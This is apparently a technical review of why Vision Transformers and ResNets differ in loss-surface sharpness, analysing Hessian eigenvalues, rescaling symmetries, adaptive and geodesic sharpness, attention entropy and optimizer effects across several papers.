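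The penalty could, however, change the two-dimensional plots, which cover much larger distances. If a network's weights have a norm of 100 and move by a tenth of that norm in a random direction, which will be almost perpendicular to the weights, the penalty rises by 0.025 × 10² = 2.5. For comparison, uniform guessing among 100 classes gives a cross-entropy of only about 4.6. Park and Kim note that the penalty determines the shape of their Swin plot, because Swin has more weights than the other ViTs. ResNet-50 has several times as many weights as ViT-Ti, so some of its steepness in the plots may come from the penalty rather than from its predictions.

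**Batch size.** Small batches exaggerate both sharpness and non-convexity. For example, if two batches have diagonal Hessians with entries (10, −4) and (−4, 10), each has a largest eigenvalue of 10 and a negative eigenvalue. Their average has entries (3, 3), which is convex and much flatter. In general, the batSch curvatures along the full dataset's sharpest direction average to the full λ_max. Each batch's largest eigenvalue is at least its curvature in that direction, so the average of these eigenvalues is at least the full λ_max. The gap depends on how much the Hessian varies between batches, which may differ between a ViT and a ResNet. Small batches could therefore reverse the sharpness ranking of the two networks, and neither paper reports eigenvalues from small and large batches for the same network.

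Park and Kim partly tested whether model size explains the difference between their results and those of Chen and colleagues. They also measured ViT-S and ResNet-101, but not the larger ViT-B. The larger networks they measured had smaller eigenvalues early in training. Late in training, the larger ViT was flat and the larger ResNet was sharp, so increasing the size did not bring their results closer to those of Chen and colleagues.

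Training stage does not explain the main disagreement, because the ViT had the smaller eigenvalues at all four points in training, including the end. It matters more for the negative eigenvalues, which Park and Kim mostly discuss for the early phase.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* found that ViTs were sharper than ResNets on CIFAR-10, so small images alone are not enough to make ViTs flatter.

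The optimizer, along with the batch size, is probably the best untested explanation for the reversal. AdamW could have made Park and Kim's ResNet sharper than SGD would have, or SGD could have made the ImageNet ResNet flatter than AdamW would have. Neither paper measures a ResNet's curvature with both optimizers.

The remaining difference is the augmentation. Park and Kim warn that measuring curvature on clean images, without the weight penalty, "would lead to incorrect results", since training minimizes a different loss. The warning is sound if the goal is to measure the curvature the optimizer encounters, but it applies only weakly to the main comparison of Chen and colleagues, because random crops and flips leave the training images close to clean ones. Measuring on clean images also puts networks trained with different augmentations on the same loss surface. Andriushchenko, Croce and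 colleagues (2023) chose clean images for this reason in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. By the same reasoning, they refused to compare different architectures at all, a standard that would rule out both of the ViT–ResNet comparisons.

### Strong augmentation raises one measure and lowers the other

Chen and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with mixup and RandAugment, which partly links the two studies. Augmentation made the network sharper by the worst-case measure but less sensitive to random noise on its weights. λ_max more than doubled, from 738.8 in the ViT trained on lightly processed images to 1659.3 in the augmented one. Noise raised the training loss by an average of 0.38 in the augmented network (from 0.85 to 1.23) and 6.01 in the other (from 0.65 to 6.66), about 16 times as much.

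A network can have a higher λ_max and still be less affected by small random noise, because random noise mostly misses the direction of highest curvature. Suppose one network has 1,000 directions of curvature 100, and another has one direction of curvature 200 and 999 of curvature 5. The second has twice the λ_max, but the sum of its curvatures, which determines the effect of small random noise, is 5,195 instead of 100,000. Chen and colleagues similarly explain their result by saying that augmentation smooths the loss along the directions that the image changes induce, but not along the direction of highest curvature.

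However, the augmented run also had a lower learning rate (0.001 instead of 0.003), a lower weight decay (0.1 instead of 0.3) and some stochastic depth. Lower weight decay normally reduces both measures in these ViTs, so it may account for part of the fall in noise sensitivity, but it makes the rise in λ_max more surprising.

Park and Kim's warning also applies more strongly here. If Chen and colleagues computed the Hessian without mixup and RandAugment, the network trained with those augmentations was not at a minimum of the loss they measured.

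The augmented ViT has greater average flatness than the ResNet-152 trained with basic preprocessing, whose loss rose by 1.53 under noise, but the ViT's λ_max is about nine times as large. The paper gives no curvature for a ResNet trained with strong augmentation, so this is not a fair comparison of the architectures, but it does show that the training recipe and the measure together can reverse the ranking.

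This resolves only part of the disagreement. Park and Kim's eigenvalues are a worst-case measure, and augmentation made the ImageNet ViT sharper by that kind of measure. But in Park and Kim's own comparison of strong and weak augmentation, strong augmentation reduced the eigenvalues early in training and produced many more negative ones. The opposite effects might come from the training stage, the batches of 16 or the images used for the measurement. Neither paper includes an experiment that separates these possibilities.

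### The same function with a different sharpness

All of these eigenvalues are also open to the objection of Dinh and colleagues that rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function. Take a network with two weights that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Let its loss be

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly and gives the same predictions. The Hessian at such a point has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its largest eigenvalue is a² + b². This eigenvalue is 2 for a = b = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10 and b = 0.1. A step of fixed length in b changes the output ten times as much at the second point as at the first.

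Larger networks have many such pairs of weights. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the rule for a network with one hidden layer. If the activation function satisfies σ(cz) = cᵖσ(z) for every positive c, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and its outgoing weight by c⁻ᵖ leaves the output unchanged. For the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, p = 1. Each neuron can have its own c.

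Andriushchenko and colleagues list the rescalings that a ViT allows. LayerNorm, which appears several times in the list, standardizes each patch vector and then multiplies its entries by learned scales.

- One can multiply the LayerNorm scales by α and divide the weights of the next linear layer by α.
- One can multiply the query weights by α and divide the key weights by α.
- One can move a factor α between the two linear layers of an MLP. This holds only approximately, because a ViT uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that does not scale exactly.
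- One can multiply a linear layer near the input by α if a LayerNorm directly follows it, since the standardization removes the factor.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021 to remove this ambiguity. It limits each weight's perturbation in proportion to the weight's own size. In the form that Andriushchenko and colleagues use, it is

S(w) = E [ max over ‖δ ⊙ |w|⁻¹‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w) ],

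where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, |w|⁻¹ holds the inverse of each weight's absolute value, and the average E runs over random subsets of the training images. In their main experiments they used subsets of 256 images and let each weight change by at most 0.2% of its value.

Harmless rescalings do not affect this measure. Suppose multiplying the weights entry by entry by a vector r leaves the function unchanged. A perturbation δ of w then corresponds to a perturbation r ⊙ δ of the rescaled weights, which has the same relative size and leads to the same function, because r ⊙ w + r ⊙ δ = r ⊙ (w + δ). The maximizations at w and r ⊙ w therefore cover the same set of functions and give the same worst loss.

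Near a minimum, with small ρ and the Euclidean norm, the formula becomes ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a modified Hessian, in which the entry for weights i and j is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight example, every entry of this matrix is 1 whenever ab = 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 2 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), as it should be.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the final classifier. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its class scores by a constant larger than one leaves its decisions unchanged but pushes both the cross-entropy and the sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured adaptive sharpness after dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation across the classes. They found that the resulting values mostly did not predict accuracy.

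### Removing the symmetries of attention

For transformers, adaptive sharpness covers only some of the ambiguity. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that the attention scores depend on the query weights W_Q and key weights W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace them with W_Q A⁻¹ and W_K Aᵀ, because

W_Q A⁻¹ (W_K Aᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q A⁻¹ A W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

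Rescaling by a single number α is the special case where A is a multiple of the identity. A general A can also mix the columns, which changes adaptive sharpness. Suppose a row of query weights is (1, 0) and A rotates it by 45 degrees to about (0.71, 0.71). Before the rotation, the second weight is zero, so measuring adaptive sharpness leaves it fixed. Afterwards both weights can move, although the network computes the same function.

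The value and output weights have the same kind of symmetry. In a layer with a single head, da Silva and colleagues count 2d² redundant dimensions among 4d² weights, or half the parameter space. The share is smaller with more heads, because each head has only its own small matrix A. For the 12 heads of ViT-B/16, with 64 dimensions each, the same count gives 2 × 12 × 64² = 98,304 redundant dimensions out of 4 × 768² = 2,359,296, or about 4% of the attention weights. That is still enough to distort λ_max, because a single badly scaled direction can dominate it.

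Their remedy, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point. The space of these merged points is called a quotient space. The measure differs from adaptive sharpness in three ways:

1. It excludes perturbations along the symmetries, which leave the function unchanged.
2. It measures the size of a perturbation with a formula that gives the same answer for every equivalent setting. For the query weights, one version replaces the ordinary squared length with Tr((W_QᵀW_Q)⁻¹ δᵀδ), where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. This divides the perturbation by the scale of the weights, as adaptive sharpness does, but also accounts for mixing between columns.
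3. It follows geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space, and looks for the highest loss at their endpoints within radius ρ.

Da Silva and colleagues approximate the geodesics for attention layers with a straight step plus a second-order correction. Dropping the correction recovers existing forms of adaptive sharpness for suitable measures of length. The symmetry allows more than one such measure, and they tried two. Their experiments cover small diagonal networks and transformers for images and text, so the results do not settle whether a ViT is sharper than a ResNet.

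More recent work develops the theory of such quotient spaces. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, show that for transformers with GELU, the symmetries of the heads give a smooth quotient space except at exceptional settings of the weights. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on a quotient space, so a lower value means a flatter solution. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared error, Miyagawa proves that this trace equals the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. If stochastic gradient descent is stable at such a solution, the paper also proves that the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. Under further assumptions about the data, a small trace limits the error on new examples.

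The theorems do not yet apply to the ViTs in this dispute. Miyagawa tested them on two-layer ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples, where all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the bound. An ImageNet ViT uses a different loss and does not fit its data exactly. Miyagawa notes that cross-entropy adds a term, so his mathematical identity no longer holds, and he leaves deep architectures for later work.

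### A rough correction with the published numbers

Chen and colleagues report no symmetry-corrected sharpness, but for ViT-B/16 they give λ_max and the weight norm ‖w‖ at four strengths of weight decay. From these we can compute a crude correction, λ_max‖w‖². A step of length r‖w‖ in the direction of highest curvature raises the loss by about ½λ_max‖w‖²r², so this product measures sensitivity to a step of fixed relative length. If scaling all the weights by α left the loss unchanged, λ_max would shrink by a factor of α² and ‖w‖² would grow by the same factor, leaving the product unchanged.

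The products in the table are calculated from the published values.

| Training | Weight decay | ‖w‖ | λ_max | λ_max‖w‖² (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.2 | 339.8 | 507.4 | 58.6 | 74.2% |
| AdamW | 0.3 | 269.3 | 738.8 | 53.6 | 74.6% |
| AdamW | 0.4 | 236.7 | 1548.9 | 86.8 | 74.7% |
| AdamW | 0.5 | 211.8 | 2251.7 | 101.0 | 74.4% |
| AdamW with SAM | 0.2 | 461.4 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 79.9% |
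| AdamW with SAM | 0.3 | 353.8 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 79.9% |
| AdamW with SAM | 0.4 | 301.1 | 26.1 | 2.4 | 79.4% |
| AdamW with SAM | 0.5 | 259.6 | 45.5 | 3.1 | 78.7% |

Without SAM, raising weight decay from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies λ_max by 4.4 but the product by only 1.7, so much of the apparent sharpening comes from smaller weights. Between 0.2 and 0.3, λ_max rises by 46% while the product falls by 9%. Accuracy stays within half a percentage point throughout. With SAM, λ_max rises 3.5-fold over the same range, while the product ends only 10% higher.

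Most of SAM's effect remains after the correction. At a weight decay of 0.3, SAM cuts λ_max about 35-fold and the product about 20-fold. Moving the weights by 0.01% of their length along the steepest direction would add about 0.27 to the loss without SAM and 0.013 with it.

The sharpness gap between the two patch-based architectures mostly disappears after accounting for weight norm. The MLP-Mixer's λ_max was 2.2 times that of the ViT, but its weight norm was only 197.6. Multiplying λ_max by the squared weight norm gives about 64 million for the Mixer, 1.2 times the ViT's value. ResNet-152 would be the more interesting comparison, but Chen and colleagues do not report its weight norm.

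Combining sharpness with the norm has some theoretical support. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that simple rescalings which lower one often raise the other, so a measure that includes both is more robust. This does not always happen. In the two-weight example, going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the function unchanged but raises both λ_max and the norm, and the product grows from 4 to about 10,000. Miyagawa (2026) likewise warns in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* that symmetries often distort the raw weight norms of transformers.

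A ViT is also only partly scale-invariant. LayerNorm cancels the scale of the weights in some layers. But doubling the query and key weights quadruples the attention scores and changes the predictions, and doubling the final classifier's weights doubles the class scores. The 1.7-fold and 20-fold figures are therefore rough estimates of how much sharpness remains after allowing for weight size.

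## Causes proposed for the sharpness

Part of the ViT's sharpness comes from the size of its weights, which depends on weight decay. Chen and colleagues also proposed architectural causes. They argued that curvature builds up from layer to layer and that networks without convolutions overfit more easily, and they found signs that such networks are harder to train. Later papers propose self-attention itself and the optimizer as causes. The original paper said little about the optimizer, which now looks like the strongest candidate for explaining the sharpness gap between ViTs and ResNets.

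### Curvature building up through the layers

Chen and colleagues explained the build-up with a recursive formula for the Hessian of a plain multilayer network. Layer k multiplies its input a_{k−1} by a weight matrix and applies an activation function f to each entry:

h_k = W_k a_{k−1},  a_k = f(h_k).

Take a single image and change W_k by a small matrix Δ. The layer's input stays the same, so h_k moves by Δa_{k−1}. If 𝓗_k is the Hessian of the loss with respect to h_k, the second-order part of the change in loss is

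½ (Δa_{k−1})ᵀ 𝓗_k (Δa_{k−1}).

The Hessian with respect to the weights of layer k is therefore

H_k = (a_{k−1}a_{k−1}ᵀ) ⊗ 𝓗_k,

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. For one image, the largest eigenvalue of H_k is the squared length of the layer's input times the largest eigenvalue of 𝓗_k.

The recursion comes from asking how 𝓗_k depends on the layer above. A small change δ in h_k changes a_k by B_kδ, where B_k is a diagonal matrix of the slopes f′(h_k). This in turn changes h_{k+1} by W_{k+1}B_kδ, so

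𝓗_k = B_k W_{k+1}ᵀ 𝓗_{k+1} W_{k+1} B_k + D_k.

The diagonal matrix D_k accounts for the curvature of the activation function. Its entries are f″(h_k) times the derivative of the loss with respect to a_k.

As the curvature calculation moves back from the output, each layer multiplies the curvature by that layer's weights twice. With one neuron per layer and a slope of 1, a weight of 1.2 multiplies the curvature by 1.44 at each layer, or about 55-fold over 11 layers. A weight of 0.9 shrinks it to about a tenth over the same 11 layers. Under the formula, then, curvature can grow towards the input but does not have to.

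To see where the curvature sits, Chen and colleagues computed λ_max for parts of each network, holding the other weights fixed:

| Weights that vary | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 300.4 | 1042.3 |
| First block | 44.4 | 239.3 |
| Sixth block | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Last block | 26.9 | 5.1 |
| All self-attention layers (ViT) or position-mixing MLPs (Mixer) | 179.8 | 95.8 |
| All other MLPs | 281.4 | 417.9 |
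| Whole network | 738.8 | 1644.4 |

The MLP-Mixer fits the explanation well. Its curvature grows 47-fold from the last block to the first, or about 42% per block. In the ViT it grows only 1.65-fold, or about 5% per block, and then jumps almost sevenfold at the patch embedding. Steady accumulation would not produce that jump, which may instead come from the factor a_{k−1}a_{k−1}ᵀ, because the embedding layer reads raw pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so many patch vectors point in much the same direction and their contributions add up. Nobody seems to have tested this.

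The ViT's curvature is also spread across the network. No single part in the table reaches half of the whole network's λ_max, so the steepest direction must change weights in several parts at once. The MLPs of all 12 blocks together have a λ_max of 281.4, although none of the three blocks in the table exceeds 44.4.

The formula leaves out self-attention, skip connections and LayerNorm, so it is at best a rough guide to a ViT. It also fits poorly with the comparison it should explain, because ResNet-152 has many more layers over which curvature could accumulate than ViT-B/16, yet its λ_max is only a quarter as large. Chen and colleagues give no per-layer figures for the ResNet. A good test would be to train ViTs of different depths with the same recipe. If λ_max did not grow with depth, accumulation would be a poor explanation.

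SAM's effect on the layers does not establish the cause of the sharpness either. SAM cuts λ_max to 3.8 in the ViT's patch embedding and 1.7 in its first block, but it also raises the weight norm of the whole network by almost a third, which should make the recursion amplify curvature more. Chen and colleagues point instead to the slopes in B_k, which are close to zero for inactive neurons. SAM makes far fewer neurons active in the first layers of the MLP-Mixer, but the change in the ViT is smaller, and under 10% of the ViT's neurons are active in most layers anyway.

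### Weak inductive bias and the softmax ablation

A network with few built-in assumptions can fit its training images in many ways, including ways that fail on new images. Chen and colleagues suspected that this freedom leads to sharp solutions. Mixer-B/16 has fewer weights than ViT-B/16, but it reached a lower training loss, a lower accuracy and a higher λ_max. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to softmax, which forces the ViT's mixing weights to be positive and sum to one, while the MLP-Mixer's can have any sign and size.

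They tested this with the softmax-free version of ViT-B/16 mentioned earlier:

| | With softmax | Without softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 74.6% | 70.5% |
| λ_max | 738.8 | 1236.2 |
| Mean training loss after random noise | 6.66 | 7.01 |

The network without softmax fits the training images better and new images worse, so softmax seems to reduce overfitting. The experiment provides less evidence about the inductive bias that separates ViTs from ResNets, because attention is global with or without softmax and neither version has a built-in bias toward relating nearby pixels. Removing softmax also lets the attention output grow with the size of the scores and the number of patches, which could change the curvature even without overfitting. The paper reports one run and no separate tuning for the network without softmax.

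The 67% rise in λ_max is also smaller than the doubling that came from raising weight decay from 0.3 to 0.4.

The weight-decay runs are also evidence against a general link between fitting the training set closely and ending at a sharp point. As weight decay rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the training loss rose from 0.51 to 0.98 and λ_max more than quadrupled, and the network that fitted best was the flattest. Strong augmentation likewise raised both the training loss and λ_max.

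Under cross-entropy loss, confident predictions reduce one source of curvature. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the class scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the first class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The rest of the network can still make the total curvature large.

One could test the inductive-bias explanation directly by adding convolutions to a ViT in stages and measuring λ_max at each stage. Chen and colleagues trained hybrids that feed a ResNet's output into a ViT, and these gained less from SAM, but the paper reports only their accuracy.

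### Trainability and the neural tangent kernel

Chen and colleagues also report that ViTs and MLP-Mixers are harder to optimize, using a measure based on the neural tangent kernel. For two images x and x′, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ,

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs for image x with respect to all its weights. The kernel describes how much a gradient step on one image changes the predictions for another.

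Suppose gradient descent minimizes a squared error and the kernel stays constant. The error along an eigenvector of the kernel then shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ per step, where η is the step size and λᵢ the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue λ₁ limits how big η can be, and the smallest eigenvalue λ_m determines how long the slowest part of the error takes to disappear. With η = 1/λ₁, that part shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, where

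κ = λ₁/λ_m

is the condition number. Halving it takes about 0.69κ steps.

The reported values of κ are 2801.6 for ResNet-152, 4205.3 for ViT-B/16 and 14468.0 for Mixer-B/16. In this idealized setting, the slowest-shrinking part of the error would take about 1,900 steps to halve in the ResNet, 2,900 in the ViT and 10,000 in the MLP-Mixer.

The paper says that κ "diverges" for the ViT and the MLP-Mixer, but these numbers do not show that. Divergence means growth without limit as some other quantity, such as depth, increases, and the paper gives only one value per architecture. The ViT's κ is only 1.5 times the ResNet's, and the MLP-Mixer's is about five times the ResNet's.

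Even the factor of 1.5 is uncertain because of how it was computed. Chen and colleagues computed the kernel at initialization and averaged over 48×48 blocks because the full kernel was too large. They also replaced the GELU activations of the ViT and the MLP-Mixer with ReLU to match the ResNet. They had noticed that smoother activations give smaller condition numbers, so the actual ViT, which uses GELU, probably has a κ closer to the ResNet's.

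A large κ also does not clearly lead to a sharp minimum. For squared error, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel, up to a constant. A large λ₁ would therefore mean high curvature at initialization. But κ can also be large because λ_m is tiny, and the paper does not report the two eigenvalues separately. Poor trainability also did not stop the networks from fitting the data, since the MLP-Mixer has both the largest κ and the lowest training loss. The strongest support for this explanation is that κ and λ_max rank the three architectures in the same order, which is weak evidence with only three networks.

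### What an attention layer adds to the Hessian

The recursive formula above ignores attention. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, worked out the exact Hessian of one self-attention layer with squared error. The layer computes

F(X) = A(X) X W_V,  A(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_K),

where the rows of X are the patch or word vectors, and d_K is the length of a query or key. The data enter three times, through the queries, the keys and the values.

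The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first is the Gauss–Newton part, which never adds downward curvature for this loss. The second contains the layer's second derivatives multiplied by its current errors, and can add curvature in either direction.

For the value weights, the Gauss–Newton part has the same structure as in an ordinary MLP and grows with the square of the size of X, while the other part is zero. For the query and key weights, the Gauss–Newton part grows with the sixth power of the size of X, and the other part, leaving aside the errors, grows with the fifth. These powers are higher because a change in the query or key weights alters the attention scores, which already contain X twice, and the scores then reweight X once more.

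Ormaniec and colleagues checked the growth rates on a single transformer block trained with cross-entropy to add digits. The Hessian's value block grew with the square of the input vectors' size and its query block with the fifth power, so doubling the size of the vectors would multiply the value block by 4 and the query block by 32.

Attention is not necessarily sharp, since raising an input smaller than 1 to a high power makes it smaller. At initialization, the entries of the query block were about 100 times smaller than those of the value block. The analysis mainly shows that the parts of an attention layer can have very different curvatures, which may be why transformers need optimizers that adapt the step size to each weight.

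**Softmax.** Without softmax, the entries of the query and value blocks had similar sizes, and neither block had negative curvature. The authors suggest that softmax could cause the negative eigenvalues that Park and Kim found in ViTs. The theory makes no clear prediction for λ_max, and removing softmax increased it in the ImageNet ablation.

An attention layer multiplies two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, where a single matrix could express the same scores. This adds another term to the Hessian. The two-weight loss from the previous section, ½(ab − 1)², is a simple example. As a function of the product c = ab, the loss is ½(c − 1)², which has curvature 1 everywhere. As a function of a and b separately, its Hessian at a = b = 0 has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1, so splitting c into two factors creates a direction that curves downwards. The extra term vanishes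 at a perfect fit, where ab = 1.

The Hessian depends more strongly on the data as attention layers are stacked. In a stack of D attention layers without softmax, each diagonal block of the Hessian contains 3^D copies of the covariance of the input vectors, because every layer uses the previous layer's output three times. Two layers give nine copies, so doubling the inputs multiplies the block by 4⁹, or about 260,000. In an MLP without activation functions, the blocks depend on the data only quadratically at any depth. ViT-B/16 applies LayerNorm before every attention layer, which resets the scale of the vectors and should prevent most of this growth.

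In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the self-attention weights together had a λ_max of 179.8, lower than that of the MLPs (281.4) or the patch embedding (300.4). These figures don't directly support attributing the sharpness to the attention weights, but attention could still raise the curvature of the other parts, since the effects of changes to their weights pass through it.

### Attention entropy collapse

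Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, connected sharpness to how narrowly each patch distributes its attention. They measured this with the entropy of each row of the attention matrix,

−Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ.

In ViT-B/16, which has 196 patches and a class token, the entropy of a patch's attention is ln 197 ≈ 5.28 if the patch attends equally to all positions, and 0 if it attends to only one. Across several tasks, very low entropy occurred together with an oscillating or diverging loss.

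They also proved a lower bound on the entropy. Let s be the product of the largest singular values of W_K W_Qᵀ and XXᵀ. For 197 positions, the bound is 5.28 at s = 0, about 3.7 at s = 5 and about 0.09 at s = 10. Fairly moderate growth in the query and key weights can therefore make collapse possible, but not inevitable.

To test for a causal link, Zhai and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and suddenly multiplied all attention scores by ten, by lowering the temperature to 0.1. At epoch 10, during warm-up, this drove the first block's attention entropy close to zero, sharply increased λ_max and destabilized training. The temperature threshold for this collapse was between 0.15 and 0.16. At epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the network recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy than a network trained without the change.

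The temperature experiment is an intervention on the right architecture and dataset, but it changes more than the entropy. Ormaniec and colleagues show that, apart from its effect on the attention weights, a temperature t multiplies one part of the query–key Hessian by 1/t² and another by 1/t. At t = 0.1 these factors are 100 and 10, so some of the jump in curvature could come from this rescaling. The experiment also concerns sudden instability early in training, while Chen and colleagues measured networks that had finished training successfully.

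The theory even gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. The query–key part of the Hessian depends on how much the vectors that a patch attends to differ from one another. If a patch attends to only one position, there is no variation and this part becomes zero, so a fully collapsed attention layer should be flat in its query and key weights. This could fit with the temperature experiment if attention is very sensitive when it is close to switching between positions and flat once it has settled, but neither paper tests that.

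Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, separated entropy from sharpness in a much smaller transformer. They generated seven parallel time series with a linear rule that the network could represent exactly, then trained one attention layer and a linear output layer to predict the continuation. The network overfitted badly. After one epoch, each series attended almost only to itself, and λ_max ended up very high.

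They then changed the training in three ways:

- With the attention weights frozen at their random starting values, λ_max was lower by orders of magnitude and the predictions improved. If the Hessian covered only the trainable weights, part of this drop is automatic, because removing weights from a Hessian cannot raise its largest eigenvalue.
- With SAM, λ_max fell by a factor of about 10,000 and the network found the correct rule, but the entropy stayed nearly as low as before.
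- With σReparam, a method by Zhai and colleagues that divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number, the entropy was high but the network did not find the rule.

The SAM result is the most informative because it shows that a transformer can have low attention entropy and low curvature at the same time. Ilbert and colleagues concluded that entropy collapse is harmless in this task. Seven time series are very different from 196 image patches, so this does not rule out a role for entropy in ViTs. σReparam clearly makes ViT-B training more stable. When Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up on ImageNet, seven diverged with ordinary training, while all eight converged with σReparam. They measured convergence and accuracy, so their results do not show whether the resulting ViTs were flatter.

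### How the optimizer limits curvature

During full-batch gradient descent with step size η, λ_max tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, the stability limit described earlier, and then hovers there. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. On an exactly quadratic loss, the weights would diverge above this limit, but on a real loss surface the oscillations push them back towards flatter regions. Why the curvature rises is still poorly understood.

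The step size thus limits sharpness. With η = 0.01, full-batch gradient descent cannot stay for long where λ_max is far above 200. Momentum in its standard form, with a coefficient of 0.9, raises the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η.

In the ImageNet comparison, the limit for the ResNet is about 2.4 at its peak learning rate of 1.6, but the trained network had a λ_max of 179.8. These numbers are compatible because the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, and the limit rises above 179.8 only when η drops below about 0.021, in roughly the last 7% of the decay. If the ResNet stayed within the limit, most of its final curvature appeared in the last few epochs. The full-batch rule is only approximate here, since SGD on smaller batches often stays at lower curvature.

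For Adam and AdamW, the limit applies to a rescaled Hessian, which Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) wrote as P⁻¹H in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. P is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each weight is roughly the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. In full-batch training with Adam's usual settings, the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H rose to about 38/η and stayed there, while λ_max of the ordinary Hessian usually kept rising.

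For a single weight, the condition for stability is

λ ≤ 38√ν / η.

At the ViT's peak learning rate of 0.003, 38/η is about 12,700. If √ν is 0.01, the weight is stable up to a curvature of about 127. If the curvature grows past that, the weight starts to oscillate and its gradients grow, which might raise √ν to 0.1. The limit is then about 1,270, and the weight can continue into the sharper region. Ordinary gradient descent cannot raise its limit this way, because its step size does not respond to the oscillation.

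Cohen and colleagues observed this cycle in a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 at a small learning rate. At a larger learning rate, the network often escaped to a region where the ordinary curvature was also lower. In a control, they fixed P at a value taken from the middle of an earlier run, and λ_max mostly stopped rising once training reached the limit. This is good evidence that the continuing adjustment of P lets Adam reach sharper regions.

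They then compared Adam with momentum on the same networks, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Among runs that reached a given training loss in the same number of steps, Adam ended at a much sharper point. Matching runs by speed matters because momentum with a small learning rate found sharper solutions than Adam with a large one. They also cite a 2020 measurement by Diego Granziol in which a VGG network trained with an adaptive optimizer was 40 times as sharp as one trained with SGD.

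Cohen and colleagues list the fourfold difference in sharpness between ViT-B/16, trained with AdamW, and ResNet-152, trained with SGD, among the findings that fit their account. Park and Kim trained both architectures with AdamW on CIFAR-100 and found that the ResNet was sharper. This result also fits the account, though their study differed in many other ways.

The distinction between the ordinary and rescaled Hessians also weakens one part of the entropy-collapse argument. Zhai and colleagues attributed the unstable runs to λ_max exceeding 38/η. That limit applies to the rescaled Hessian, but as they describe the calculation, they used the ordinary one. Although they did measure a jump in curvature, the ordinary Hessian's λ_max exceeding 38/η does not by itself explain the instability.

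### Recent work on Adam and Muon

*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), which includes a ViT among its test networks, also describes the ordinary curvature as able to keep rising under Adam. For small-batch training, *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites Andreyev and Beneventano (2025), who found that SGD settles near a limit on the curvature along the gradients of individual batches. The λ_max of the full dataset is therefore only an indirect guide to how SGD behaves.

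Muon, an optimizer that many recent language models use, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update's singular values are all roughly equal. Čović and colleagues used it to train a small fully connected network on part of CIFAR-10 and measured the curvature after the corresponding rescaling. This curvature rose well above the limit that holds for Adam, but training did not diverge. The ordinary λ_max rose until the network had converged and then dropped quickly, whereas under Adam it levelled off. The researchers suspect that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the steepest directions, but they did not test this.

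Muon's sharpness relative to other optimizers can also depend on the training schedule. In the same group's convolutional networks, Muon gave lower adaptive sharpness than both Adam and SGD at a fixed learning rate (0.82), but higher than both with a decaying learning rate (0.71). A statement such as "AdamW finds sharper minima than SGD" is therefore incomplete without the learning rate and its schedule. The differences can be even larger among methods that use approximate second derivatives, as in Shin and colleagues' ResNet-32 experiments.

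### Which causes have experimental tests

| Proposed cause | Intervention | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up through layers | None found | – | The formula omits attention and skip connections |
| Weak inductive bias | Chen and colleagues removed softmax from ViT-B/16 | λ_max rose by 67% | Does not change locality; one run |
| Poor trainability | None found | – | Kernel computed before training |
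| Learned attention | Ilbert and colleagues froze the attention weights | λ_max fell by orders of magnitude | Tiny model, no images |
| Low attention entropy | Zhai and colleagues lowered the temperature in ViT-B/16 | λ_max jumped during warm-up | Temperature also rescales the Hessian |
| Optimizer | Cohen and colleagues trained the same networks with Adam and momentum | Adam was sharper at equal training speed | No ViT in the comparison |

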